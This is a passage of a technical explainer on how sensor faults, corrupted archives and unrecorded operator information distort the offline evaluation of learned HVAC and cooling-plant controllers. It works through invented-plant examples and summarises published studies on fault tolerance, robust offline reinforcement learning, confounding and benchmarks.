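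The simulation keeps the true level separate from the sensor's reading, which includes noise, drift and gaps. The reference is an "oracle" controller that applies the rule to the true level. A raw controller applies it to the latest reading and repeats its last action when a reading is missing. A filtered controller uses the median of the last three readings. A fault-aware controller also rejects implausible values and jumps, and uses occupancy when it has no estimate. In each of up to 100 repetitions, all controllers have the same occupancy, weather and sensor errors, so any differences between them come from their decisions.

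With normal sensor errors, the raw controller disagreed with the oracle in 2.59% of decisions, split almost evenly between unnecessary and missed ventilation. The outcomes were still practically identical, as the share of time above 1,000 ppm differed by about 0.01 percentage points and average energy use by less than 0.01%. The table shows results under harsher conditions, with comfort scored from 0 to 100.

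| Condition | Raw: decisions that differ | Raw: comfort lost | Filtered: decisions that differ | Filtered: comfort lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 2.59% | 0.001 | 6.31% | 0.11 |
| 8 times the normal drift | 7.00% | 0.08 | 8.6% | 0.18 |
| 20% of readings missing | 3.89% | 0.03 | 6.9% | 0.18 |
| 4 times the drift and 20% missing | 5.25% | 0.06 | 7.4% | 0.21 |

Before running the tests, Saad Saoud set three thresholds for a material difference: disagreement in 10% of decisions, a change of 2 percentage points in the time above 1,000 ppm, or a loss of one comfort point. None of the 48 combinations of controller and sensor condition in the main grid crossed any of them. Even with 25% more occupants and outdoor air 5 °C warmer, the raw controller disagreed with the oracle in only 2.28% of decisions.

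Filtering made the decisions worse. A median of three readings lags the true level by up to half an hour, so the filtered controller reacted late whenever the level crossed the threshold. The fault-aware controller included the same filter and did no better. Saad Saoud also tested jump rejection and the fallback to occupancy without the filter, and they made almost no difference.

Changed decisions are a poor measure of harm, at least in this building. Saad Saoud explains that unnecessary and missed ventilation cancelled out, that the air responds slowly to a short mistake, and that most disagreements occurred close to the threshold, where the two choices are about equally good. The design may also have made the test easy. Even the oracle only reduced the time above 1,000 ppm from 48.2% to 41.3%, so the extra ventilation usually could not bring a busy zone below the threshold. In most steps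 the true level was probably so far from 1,000 ppm that a moderate error could not change the decision.

The drift was a random walk averaging zero. Saad Saoud notes that a persistent bias may do more damage and still needs testing. If a sensor always reads 100 ppm low, a threshold of 1,000 ppm is effectively 1,100 ppm. Averages over 20 zones can also hide one badly ventilated zone if its neighbours' sensors err in the other direction.

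The controllers' ranking depended on the weights given to air quality, energy and comfort. When energy had the most weight, the best controller apart from the oracle was the one that never added ventilation. An earlier experiment shows that a sensor fault can improve an energy-only score in the same way.

### An earlier fault-tolerant controller

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning*, designed a building controller to withstand faulty thermometers. Its first neural network predicts the current room temperature from the last 20 steps of readings and actions. A second compares this prediction with the thermometer's reading and picks the one that looks more credible. The third, a learned controller, uses the selected temperature to choose the airflow.

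The team trained the predictor on eight days of operation under a simple on-off controller, with random faults in a tenth of the readings because some exposure to faults improved its predictions. Eight days is very little data, so they first trained the predictor on output from a simplified physical model of the building.

The system was tested in simulated buildings in a Californian August, with a comfort range of 19 to 24 °C. In some tests, each one-minute reading had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random number between 10 and 40 °C. The table gives results for a building with four zones. Violations are the average rate at which the temperature left the comfort range, and energy cost is relative to the ordinary controller without faults.

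| Chance that a reading is false | Ordinary: violations | Ordinary: energy cost | Fault-tolerant: violations | Fault-tolerant: energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 100 | 0.8% | 100 |
| 20% | 11.5% | 91 | 0.7% | 103 |
| 40% | 22.2% | 85 | 0.8% | 117 |
| 80% | 48.1% | 73 | 1.2% | 124 |

The ordinary controller's energy cost fell as its thermometers got worse, probably because many of the false readings showed a cold room and it stopped cooling. A back-test that scored only energy would have given the controller a better score with faulty thermometers than with working ones. The fault-tolerant system kept the rooms comfortable, but its energy cost was up to 25% higher, peaking when 60% of the readings were false. In a single-zone building, the increase was at most 8%.

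Longer faults were harder to handle. When faults started with a probability of 10% per step and lasted five steps, violations averaged 8.8% with the fault-tolerant system and 29.3% with the ordinary one. About 36% of the readings in that test were false, assuming a new fault can start only after the previous one ends. The fault-tolerant system had almost no violations when 40% of readings were false, each independently of the others, so fault length seems to matter more than the number of false readings.

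Random numbers between 10 and 40 °C are also fairly easy to recognise. Xu and colleagues point out that bias and drift cause more than a quarter of the faults in one common type of air-supply unit, but their experiments include neither. A thermometer that reads 1 °C high gives plausible values all day. The predictor uses the same thermometer's history, so its prediction would probably be about 1 °C high too, and the second network would be choosing between two wrong values.

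### Substitute readings

Predicting a reading from other sensors avoids this problem. Engineers call such predictions virtual sensors and also use them for quantities that are difficult to measure. But virtual sensors depend on real ones, which have faults of their own.

Brandt and colleagues measured how much sensor faults affect model accuracy on nine data sets, including data from a simulated chemical plant, batteries, air quality and racing cars. They corrupted one input at a time with each of their ten faults, at 20 levels of severity up to three standard deviations of the input. Every type of model they tested did worse under at least one fault than always guessing the average of the training data. The neural network that was most accurate on clean data was also the most fragile, with an average error about 2.1 times as large under faults as without them. For a method based on decision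 trees, the ratio was 1.3.

Stuck values increased error the most on average, but the effect varied widely between systems. Six of the nine models stayed within 1% of their clean error on the chemical plant, while every model's error at least doubled on the batteries. Results from one system are therefore a poor guide to results on another.

Three training methods made one of the networks more robust, but all three made it less accurate on clean data. With one of them, which hides whole sensors at random during training, the error rose by only about 3% when the operator already knew which sensor had failed and replaced its values with their training average. Recognising the fault is the difficult step, especially when a sensor drifts slowly within its normal range. Brandt and colleagues corrupted only one sensor at a time, whereas a power cut or a network failure can affect many sensors at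 once.

Ali and colleagues fill gaps in a sensor's data without using other sensors. For each unit and each five-minute slot of the day, they keep a running average that gives half its weight to the latest day, and they never update it with filled-in values. They replace a missing 15:00 reading with that unit's average for 15:00, which is reasonable on an ordinary day but poor on the first day of a heatwave. Their cleaning rules also limit temperatures to a physical range, but they acknowledge that a false reading within that range still distorts their temperature forecast once before later readings correct it.

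A substitute learned from the archive can also mislead a back-test because the candidate can change the relationships between sensors. Suppose the load meter in the invented plant fails and software estimates the load from energy use, based on records at 6 °C. Assume for simplicity that energy use is proportional to load and that raising the setpoint from 6 °C to 8 °C cuts it by 10% at every load. With the plant at 8 °C and a true load of 520 kW, the estimate is 468 kW, so candidate A keeps the setpoint at 8 °C. It would stay there until the true load passed about 556 kW. Adding the setpoint as an input could correct the estimate, but the archive has no high-load hours at 8 °C from which to learn the correction.

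### How large an error can the candidate tolerate?

Instead of testing a list of faults, an engineer can search for the smallest error that makes the candidate unacceptable. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, do this for plants with a finite list of states. Let $Z_0$ be the assumed probability of each reading in each true state, and let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest acceptable value, measured as a reward. They look for the largest deviation $\delta$ at which even the worst possible sensor leaves the policy acceptable:

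$$\delta^* = \max\Big\{\delta \,:\, \min_{|Z - Z_0| \le \delta} V_Z(\pi) \ge V_{\min}\Big\}$$

The worst-case value never rises as $\delta$ grows, so a search that repeatedly halves the range finds the tolerance. The method treats two cases. In one, the sensor's behaviour in a given state is fixed, as with a calibration error. In the other, it can change with the history of the run, which allows more harmful errors, so the tolerance is the same or smaller. The calculation works for systems with tens of thousands of states but requires a complete model of the plant. A plant team would have to fit that model to its archive, and any errors in the model would carry over to the tolerance.

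For candidate A the search can be done by hand, again assuming that a high-load hour at 8 °C uses at most 250 kWh, which is 50 more than at 6 °C, and that there are 1.25 hours for every kilowatt above the threshold. Candidate A saves 5,400 kWh over the 1,000 hours, so 108 wrong decisions could cancel the saving, which corresponds to a meter that reads 86 kW low. If the team needs a saving of at least 3 kWh an hour to justify the controller, it can tolerate only 48 wrong decisions, or a meter that reads 38 kW low. An error of 40 kW would be slightly too large.

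The team can then calibrate the meter to well within 38 kW, or build a margin into the controller. Lowering candidate A's threshold from 500 to 460 kW keeps it out of the coverage gap even when the meter reads 40 kW low. If the meter is accurate, the margin eliminates the saving in 50 hours and reduces the overall saving from 5.4 to 4.9 kWh an hour.

Another safeguard is to return control to the existing controller. In Luo and colleagues' plants, this happened automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no allowed action, and a person had to switch the learned controller back on. Some data problems came to light only because control had been returned this way. A fault-injection replay can show how often the learned controller would find no allowed action, but not how often it would break a limit, because that depends on how the plant responds.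 The limit check also fails if the faulty sensor is the one that measures the limited quantity.

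## What if the archive itself contains wrong readings?

Wrong readings in the archive, unlike injected faults, affect both the learned controller and its score, because engineers fit both to the same rows. A mistake that the controller learned from a faulty sensor can then look correct in the back-test.

### Noise makes an effect look smaller

Random noise in an input makes a fitted model less precise, and it also shrinks the estimated effect of that input. Suppose energy use changes by $\beta$ for each degree of chilled-water temperature. The true temperature varies with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, and the thermometer adds random errors with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. A regression of energy on the thermometer's readings gives, on average,

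$$\hat\beta = \beta\,\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

With a signal spread of 2 °C and a noise spread of 1 °C, the factor is 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8. In the invented plant, water that is 2 °C warmer saves 10 kWh an hour at low load, or 5 kWh per degree. The regression would estimate 4 kWh per degree and predict a saving of 8 kWh an hour. A larger archive would narrow the interval around this estimate but would not correct it. Noise in the energy readings widens the interval but does not shrink the estimated effect.

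Noise in one input can also distort the estimated effect of another. Suppose energy use rises by 10 kWh per degree of outdoor temperature and depends on nothing else. The old rules also raised some setting by one step per degree, with an independent variation of two steps. If the outdoor thermometer has the same spreads as above, the regression gives 6.7 kWh per degree and 1.7 kWh per step of the setting, although the setting has no effect. Because the setting follows the true temperature and the thermometer is noisy, the regression attributes part of the temperature's effect to the setting. A controller trained on this model would turn the setting down, and a score from the same model would show a saving.

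Noise makes a learned plant model underestimate how long the plant's deviations last. If a room keeps 0.9 of its temperature deviation from one hour to the next, and the heating did not respond to the temperature, the same noise reduces the estimate to 0.72. After three hours the real room still has 73% of its deviation, but the modelled room has only 37%. A candidate that cools a building early, before a hot afternoon, would therefore look worse than it is.

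The shrunken estimate is still right for forecasting from an equally noisy thermometer, since part of any high reading is noise, but it is wrong for predicting what happens when a candidate policy changes the water temperature.

In a simple linear regression, random noise in the logged temperature shrinks the estimated effect of temperature by a factor equal to the share of the logged variance that is real. An engineer who knows the spread of the noise can calculate this factor and divide the estimate by it. The factor can also be estimated from two thermometers in the same pipe, because it equals the correlation between their readings if they are equally noisy and their errors are independent. If the thermometers share a source of error, the correlation is too high and the correction is too small.

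### Errors in the energy meter

In Luo et al., the reward was the negative of the plant's energy use, so an error in the energy meter changes what the controller learns to aim for. A constant offset cancels out of the difference in energy use between two controllers. A meter that reads 5% low understates the absolute saving by 5% but leaves the percentage saving unchanged.

An error that affects only some machines does more damage. The controller in those plants saved energy partly by making the condenser water, which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers, colder than the old rules did. Colder water takes more power in the towers and less in the chillers. Suppose one such change uses 10 kWh more in the towers and saves 9 kWh in the chillers. If the tower meter reads 20% low, the archive shows an increase of only 8 kWh in the towers, so the change appears to save 1 kWh overall.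 The controller would learn to make a change that wastes energy, and every scoring method would count it as an improvement.

It also matters when each setpoint was used. If the energy meter in the invented plant had drifted to 5% low by the last weeks of the archive, and all 60 hours at 8 °C came from those weeks, their true average would be 94.7 kWh, not the recorded 90. Candidate A's saving would fall from 5.4 to 2.8 kWh an hour. Spreading the 8 °C hours at random over the whole period would have largely avoided this error, because the drift would have affected both setpoints alike.

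### Constant bias and changing bias

A constant bias may do no harm if it is the same in the archive and in live operation. Suppose the load meter in the invented plant always read 40 kW high, so the recorded low-load hours had true loads below 460 kW. Candidate A would use the same meter and set 8 °C in the same kind of hour, so the recorded average of 90 kWh would still apply. If a technician corrected the meter before A went live, A would also set 8 °C at true loads between 460 and 500 kW. The archive has about 50 hours in that range, none of them at 8 °C, so the correction would create a coverage gap.

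A constant sensor bias can also cause a varying error when software combines several sensors. Plants often calculate the cooling load from the water flow and the difference between the return and supply temperatures. If one thermometer is off by 0.5 °C, the calculated load is off by 10% when the temperature difference is 5 °C and by 5% when it is 10 °C.

Recalibrating a sensor changes its bias abruptly. A chiller uses its own outlet thermometer to hold its setpoint, so if that thermometer reads 1 °C high, a setpoint of 6 °C produces water at 5 °C. After recalibration, the same setpoint produces water at 6 °C. In the invented plant, energy use then falls by 5 kWh an hour although the load, the weather and the recorded setpoint are unchanged, so the plant seems to have become more efficient. If most of the hours with an 8 °C setpoint came after the recalibration, a regression would attribute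 part of this drop to the higher setpoint.

Cleaning a heat exchanger produces a similar sudden drop in energy use, but this drop is real. Luo and colleagues had both kinds of change in their records, and the comparison they used to find sensor drift can help tell them apart. They plotted each chiller's outlet temperature against the temperature in the common supply pipe, using only periods when a single chiller was running. A jump in this plot, like the one they found, suggests recalibration, whereas cleaning should not change how well the thermometers agree. However, the two thermometers sit in slightly different places, so their readings can differ even when both are correct. If one is wrong, the plot does not show which.

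Their controller learned to compensate for one such disagreement of 2 °F by raising a chiller's setpoint. The controller could take a while to unlearn this correction after a recalibration, because the team retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far, about 10,000 rows a month. If the recalibration came after three months of operation, only about 7% of the rows would reflect it a week later.

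An engineer who knows the recalibration date can correct the earlier readings, fit the two periods separately, or add an input that marks the period. All three methods assume the error was constant between calibrations. For a slow drift, the engineer can spread the correction evenly over the months before the recalibration, which assumes a steady drift.

### Cleaning the cooling plants' records

Luo and colleagues checked the historical and live data with the facility manager and Trane, which supplied the building management systems. Besides drift, they found gaps, impossible values, jumps, stuck sensors and mismatched units. They recalculated some values or inferred them from other variables, and removed from the training set whatever they could not repair. They made a checklist of the faults at the first plant, which made the work at the second much quicker. Automatic checks caught many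 of the same faults during live operation, but the team found others by closely watching the controller's performance.

Dropping bad rows can create coverage gaps. For example, if a sensor fails mostly in very hot weather, removing its bad rows also removes the hottest hours. An engineer should therefore measure coverage after cleaning.

Recorded actions can be wrong as well. The building management system could modify the controller's action before passing it to the machines, and engineers changed the software that translated actions into commands several times during the live experiment. An archive of requested settings would then link some outcomes to actions that never took place, so a back-test needs the settings that the machines received.

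### Experiments with corrupted training data

To measure how much errors in an archive damage a learned controller, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) added errors to records from three simulated walking robots in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They altered 30% of the transitions with random noise on the scale of one standard deviation, corrupting either the readings, the actions, the rewards or the next readings. They then ran the trained controllers in the clean simulation. The table shows scores averaged over the three robots, where 0 is the score of a random controller and 100 that of an expert.

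| Learning method | Readings corrupted | Actions corrupted | Rewards corrupted | Next readings corrupted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 31.2% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 42.3% |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 68.5% |
| Robust implicit Q-learning | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 17.0% |

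EDAC, one of the leading methods at the time, trains many Q-functions and penalizes actions for which their estimates differ widely. Implicit Q-learning imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected.

Pure imitation's average loss of 0.4% is misleading because it combines a large loss with a large gain. Corrupted readings lowered its score by nearly 10%, and corrupted actions happened to raise it by about 8%. The other two kinds of corruption cannot affect imitation, which never uses rewards or next readings. Its score on clean data was also only about 24, so it had little room to fall.

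Wrong next readings did the most damage to implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and EDAC, whereas the robust method lost most when the current readings were wrong. All four methods learn from a target that adds the recorded reward to the estimated value of the next state. A wrong next reading can produce an extreme target, and a squared error lets a few extreme targets dominate the fit. Yang and colleagues replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for errors larger than a chosen $\delta$:

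$$\ell(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & |x| \le \delta \\[4pt] |x| - \dfrac{\delta}{2} & |x| > \delta \end{cases}$$

Under the Huber loss with $\delta = 1$, an error of 10 counts 19 times as much as an error of 1, instead of 100 times as much under the squared loss. The robust method also rescales the readings and uses a low quantile of the estimates from a group of Q-functions. Of the three changes, the Huber loss helped most.

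These experiments measure how well the learned controllers perform, not how accurate their scores are. But fitted Q evaluation uses the same kind of target, so wrong next readings should harm its scores for the same reason, and the Huber loss is a sensible option there too. In a plant's archive, a wrong reading is the next reading in one row and the current reading in the following row, so it causes both kinds of damage.

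*Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses data made up of whole runs, which fits a plant better. Most of its data sets are small, with 1% or 10% of the original runs. With the same 30% corruption, the robust method from 2023 averaged 29.3 points, below pure imitation at 31.1. A Decision Transformer reached 45.1 without any protection. This network predicts the next action from a sequence of past readings, actions and rewards still to come, and it does not chain value estimates together.

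Xu and colleagues raised its score to 57.8 by randomly switching off parts of the network's internal representation during training, giving less weight to records that the network predicted badly, and replacing recorded actions and rewards that lay far from the network's predictions. The last two changes treat surprising records as wrong. In the invented plant, the 60 hours at 8 °C are unusual but correct, so a method of this kind might discount or overwrite the only evidence for candidate A. It would also miss a slow drift, because each drifting reading looks normal next to its neighbours.

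Other recent methods share that assumption to some degree. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of records whose estimated value is very uncertain. *ADG* (2025) trains a diffusion model, a type of network that removes noise step by step, to tell corrupted records from clean ones and repair the data before training. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) changes the optimiser to look for solutions that small changes in the network's parameters barely affect. This improved the robust 2023 method, which was still vulnerable to corruption. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) adds errors to both the archive and the data that a controller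 collects after deployment.

*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to records in which what happened next clearly identifies the action taken. Under a combination of corruptions, ordinary training lost 12.9 and 17.8 percentage points on two benchmarks, while the reweighted version lost 6.8 and 9.8. In a plant, the equivalent is to check whether the water temperature moved towards 8 °C after the archive recorded a setpoint change to 8 °C.

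"Corrupted data" does not always mean wrong readings. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) corrupts its data by replacing 20% to 40% of the collected actions with random ones. This seems to change how the robots behaved, not how accurately their behavior was recorded. In a plant, such data could improve coverage.

Most of these experiments use errors that are either added independently to a random share of the records or chosen to do as much harm as possible. Neither kind resembles the errors of a thermometer that drifts for a year and then jumps, so the results are weak evidence about the faults that Luo and colleagues found.

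### Why the share of wrong records matters

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ask what any method can guarantee if an adversary can replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rows. The adversary does the most damage by changing rows for the combination of situation and action with the fewest records. In the invented plant, an adversary who controls 1% of the archive can replace ten rows. Replacing ten of the 60 hours at 8 °C, each showing 90 kWh, with rows showing 150 kWh would raise the average to 100 kWh and eliminate candidate A's saving. A real fault can also be concentrated in one combination, for example if a meter fails only at one setting.

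Zhang and colleagues prove that, for plants whose rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, the worst-case loss of the learned controller is at least proportional to $dH\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of wrong rows in the archive. A larger archive does not remove this loss, because the number of wrong rows grows with it. They leave open whether scoring a fixed candidate is easier than finding a good one.

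How much a method needs to know about $\varepsilon$ depends on coverage. If the archive covers every direction in the features well, robust regression works without knowing $\varepsilon$. With partial coverage, no method can do well on both clean and corrupted archives unless somebody supplies the fraction or an upper limit on it. The proof uses two actions. Suppose 5% of the rows record action 1, with an average reward of 1, and the rest record action 2, with an average of 0.5. Two explanations fit these rows equally well:

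1. The data are clean, and action 1 is better.
2. Somebody altered 5% of the rows, namely all those for action 1, whose true average is 0.

A method that finds the best action on clean archives, given enough data, has to choose action 1. Under the second explanation, that choice loses 0.5, half the range. On a running system, an engineer could find out which explanation is right by trying action 1 a few more times. With only an archive, the engineer needs outside knowledge, such as how often the meters at this plant have failed inspection. Even a simple safeguard like a trimmed average, which ignores the most extreme records, requires deciding how many to ignore.

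*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to archives with more features than runs, provided that only $s$ of the features matter. This could suit a plant with hundreds of sensors and few runs. With partial coverage, the bound on the loss grows with $\sqrt{s\kappa\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ measures how poorly the archive covers the best controller and $\varepsilon$ is the share of corrupted runs. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore reduces the bound by only 29%.

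Alongside the 2023 experiments, Yang and colleagues prove the more optimistic result that the harm to implicit Q-learning disappears as the archive grows, if total corruption grows more slowly than the number of records. This condition holds for a few isolated incidents but not for a sensor that is wrong 5% of the time.

### Information that the operators had and the archive lacks

A policy's back-test score can be wrong even when every reading in the archive is correct, if the people running the plant used information that nobody stored. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, give the example of a doctor who tends to prescribe a drug to wealthier patients, who can afford it. Wealthier patients also tend to recover better whatever they take. If the records leave out wealth, the drug looks more effective than it is.

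The same thing happens in the invented plant if, as in the earlier example, an operator prefers 8 °C when the air is dry and the archive leaves out humidity. Suppose that the setpoint has no effect on energy use at low load and that humid hours use more than dry ones:

| Low-load hours | At 8 °C | At 6 °C | Energy per hour, at either setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 dry | 54 | 246 | 87.75 kWh |
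| 300 humid | 6 | 294 | 110.25 kWh |

The 60 hours at 8 °C average 90 kWh and the 540 hours at 6 °C average 100 kWh, as in the original archive. Weighting, regression and doubly robust estimation all still estimate candidate A's use at 134 kWh an hour, but its true figure is 139.4 kWh, the same as the existing controller's.

More hours under the same operator would not remove this bias, because an archive can only show how the logged quantities vary together. A plant in which warm water saves energy and one in which it has no effect can produce the same logged data. Shi, Uehara and colleagues (2021) therefore point out in *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* that the assumption of no hidden confounders cannot be tested from the data. They simulated a system whose hidden state had two possible values and recorded 10,000 runs of 100 steps. The existing controller had a fixed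 probability of choosing the action that matched the hidden state, while the candidate chose at random.

| Probability that the existing controller matched the hidden state | True value | Naive score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4.94 | 7.0 | 5.01 |
| 50% | 4.99 | 5.004 | 5.008 |
| 25% | 5.03 | 3.008 | 5.07 |

The naive score uses the reading in place of the full state. It is correct only when the existing controller's actions were unrelated to the hidden state. Otherwise, it can be too high or too low.

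A hidden state can also reverse the ranking of two policies. Tennenholtz and colleagues simulated ten million short medical histories in which doctors acted partly on unrecorded impressions. Once those impressions had more than a moderate influence, importance sampling ranked a worse policy above the doctors' own. Confounding does not always bias a score, though. In another environment, which the researchers had searched for, importance sampling stayed accurate despite the hidden information.

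One advantage of running a plant on a fixed program is that the program's actions have no hidden reasons if the archive contains every input it uses. An engineer can check this by reading the program. However, a fixed program usually leaves larger coverage gaps than an operator does.

### Corrections for hidden information

The simplest remedy is to find the missing information. A weather service may still have the humidity for every hour in the archive, and operators may have recorded in the shift logs why they changed a setpoint.

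If nobody recorded the hidden quantity, readings that depend on it can sometimes take its place. Suppose the invented plant logs whether the water from the cooling tower is cool or warm. It is cool in 80% of dry hours and 20% of humid hours, and the humidity does not change from one hour to the next. An engineer can then split the 60 hours at 8 °C by the reading one hour earlier:

| Reading an hour earlier | Hours at 8 °C | Share with a cool reading now | Mean energy |
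|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | about 44 | 78.4% | 88.4 kWh |
| Warm | about 16 | 61.5% | 94.7 kWh |

The next step is to find one number for a cool reading and one for a warm reading, $b_c$ and $b_w$, that reproduce both averages:

$$0.784\,b_c + 0.216\,b_w = 88.4, \qquad 0.615\,b_c + 0.385\,b_w = 94.7$$

The solution gives $b$ values of about 80 and 118 kWh. Half the readings over all 600 low-load hours are cool and half are warm, so the engineer gets the correct estimate of energy use at 8 °C, 99 kWh, without needing the humidity. Shi and colleagues call a function like $b$ a bridge function and show how to estimate such functions for long runs and many sensors, using flexible models such as neural networks.

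The method relies on strong assumptions. The readings must respond clearly enough to the hidden humidity, and the operator must have acted on the humidity itself, not on these readings. Once the humidity is known, the earlier reading must not help predict the current reading or the energy use. A biased thermometer breaks this last condition, because the same error enters both readings.

The correction also needs far more data. If hourly energy use has a standard deviation of 15 kWh, as assumed earlier, the 95% interval around 99 kWh is at least ± 13 kWh, so it includes the naive figure of 90 kWh. Narrowing it to ± 3 kWh would take about 1,100 independent hours at 8 °C instead of 60 hours.

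Tennenholtz and colleagues had earlier used past and future readings in this way for systems with a finite list of states. Their method inverts tables of probabilities, which fails if each hidden state is independent of the one before and becomes unstable if the readings are only weakly related. In one of their simulations, the variance of the corrected score grew as the hidden information became more influential. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) extends the idea to continuous readings and to candidates that use the whole history. Its method requires two stand-ins for the hidden state at each step. The first must be linked to the outcome only through the hidden state and the action, and the second must be linked to the action only through the hidden state.

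Bennett and Kallus note that no correction is possible without some assumption, and they list alternatives from other researchers. One is to assume a limit on how strongly the hidden information could have influenced the actions, and report a range of possible values. The limit comes from judgement, since the data cannot confirm it. Another is to find an instrument, something that shifted the actions and affected the outcome only through them. Shift rotas might work if some operators prefer warmer water, but only if those operators do not also run the fans differently.

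A third alternative works even when the hidden information takes a very general form, but it requires the probability with which the existing controller chose each action, accounting for any influence of the hidden information. Software that draws the setpoint at random can store these probabilities with every row, but human operators do not record them.

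## How well have offline scores predicted live results?

Measuring the error in an offline score requires running the policy and comparing the results. Operators rarely agree to run a policy that scored poorly, so plants produce few comparisons, mostly for policies that scored well. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where a policy can easily run a thousand times, and from robot arms, where a failed attempt wastes a few minutes.

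### Absolute error, rank correlation and regret

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, compare offline and live results with three measures that many later studies also use. Absolute error is the distance between a candidate's offline score $\hat V_i$ and its live value $V_i$, usually averaged over the $N$ candidates. Rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between candidate $i$'s place in the offline order and its place in the live order, and there are no ties,

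$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat V_i - V_i| \qquad\qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

If the offline score measures error, the offline ranking starts with the smallest error, so 1 still means full agreement and −1 means a reversed order.

Regret measures how much worse the candidate with the best offline score performs live than the best candidate. If a team can try the top $k$ candidates live, regret@$k$ compares the best of those $k$ with the best of all.

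Suppose the invented cooling plant has five more candidates, C to G, and that somebody has run them all.

| Candidate | Live energy per hour | Score from method 1 | Score from method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 134 kWh | 144 kWh | 136.2 kWh |
| D | 135 kWh | 145 kWh | 136.4 kWh |
| E | 136 kWh | 146 kWh | 136.0 kWh |
| F | 137 kWh | 147 kWh | 135.8 kWh |
| G | 138 kWh | 148 kWh | 135.6 kWh |

Method 1 is off by 10 kWh every time, yet its rank correlation is 1 and its regret is zero. Method 2 is off by only 1.4 kWh on average, but its rank correlation is −0.9. It ranks G first, although G is the worst of the five, for a regret of 4 kWh. Trying its top two, G and F, would reduce the regret to 3 kWh.

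Method 1 is the better choice for a team that only wants to know which candidate to try, but it is useless for predicting the owner's bill. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction and adds that a team may still need an absolute figure to judge the cost and danger of deployment.

Regret figures from different papers are hard to compare because authors scale them differently. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (2023) divides regret by the value of the best policy, which would give method 2 a regret of 3%. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, divide it by the gap between the best and the worst candidate, which would give method 2 a regret of 100%.

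### Benchmarks in simulators

Fu and colleagues built their benchmark from simulated control tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid with 21 joints run. Each task came with an archive and 10 to 96 policies to score. They measured each policy's live value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes in the simulator. They left out the existing controllers' action probabilities, because practical systems often mix learned parts with hard-coded rules and can't log these probabilities.

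In the easy half of the benchmark, the archives came from learning agents that had tried many actions. The candidate policies had learned from those archives, so they chose actions much like those in the data. In the hard half, the archives came from random behaviour, human operators or partly trained agents. The candidates had learned separately, by live trial and error, and for many tasks they were snapshots that ranged from nearly random to expert.

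*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained many versions of three learning algorithms on simulated tasks and scored them with fitted Q evaluation. For the two algorithms that keep a policy close to the recorded actions, the rank correlation between scores and actual performance was above 0.9 on most tasks, and the regret was often close to zero. For the third, which has no such constraint, the correlation was quite low on the hardest tasks. Running fitted Q evaluation separately also ranked the versions better than the value estimates that the algorithms produced during training.

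*Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reported that a fitted model of the system's transitions performed best on the benchmark, well ahead of fitted Q evaluation, weighting and doubly robust estimation.

An archive from a working plant contains much less experimentation than most of these data sets. *NeoRL*, a 2022 benchmark by Qin, Zhang and colleagues, therefore uses data collected more cautiously. Its 52 tasks include simulated industrial control, energy storage in buildings, stock trading, sales promotion and walking robots. In most of them, the existing controller took the action it estimated to be best in at least 80% of steps and added a little noise in the rest.

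The team trained seven learning algorithms with many settings, then chose one version of each in three ways: by running every version in the simulator, by fitted Q evaluation, and by self-normalised importance weighting. Both offline methods used a separate test archive, recorded by a controller that had not contributed to the training data. The table gives the average ranks of four of the ten contestants, where 1 is best.

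| How the team chose the version | Existing controller without noise | Pure imitation | Conservative Q-learning | Critic-regularised regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running it in the simulator | 4.88 | 5.04 | 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.35 | 4.56 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 3.69 | 3.77 | 4.60 | 4.42 |

Conservative Q-learning clearly outperformed the existing controller when its best version was selected. But when versions were selected using either offline score, the existing controller outperformed every learned policy except the one trained to imitate it.

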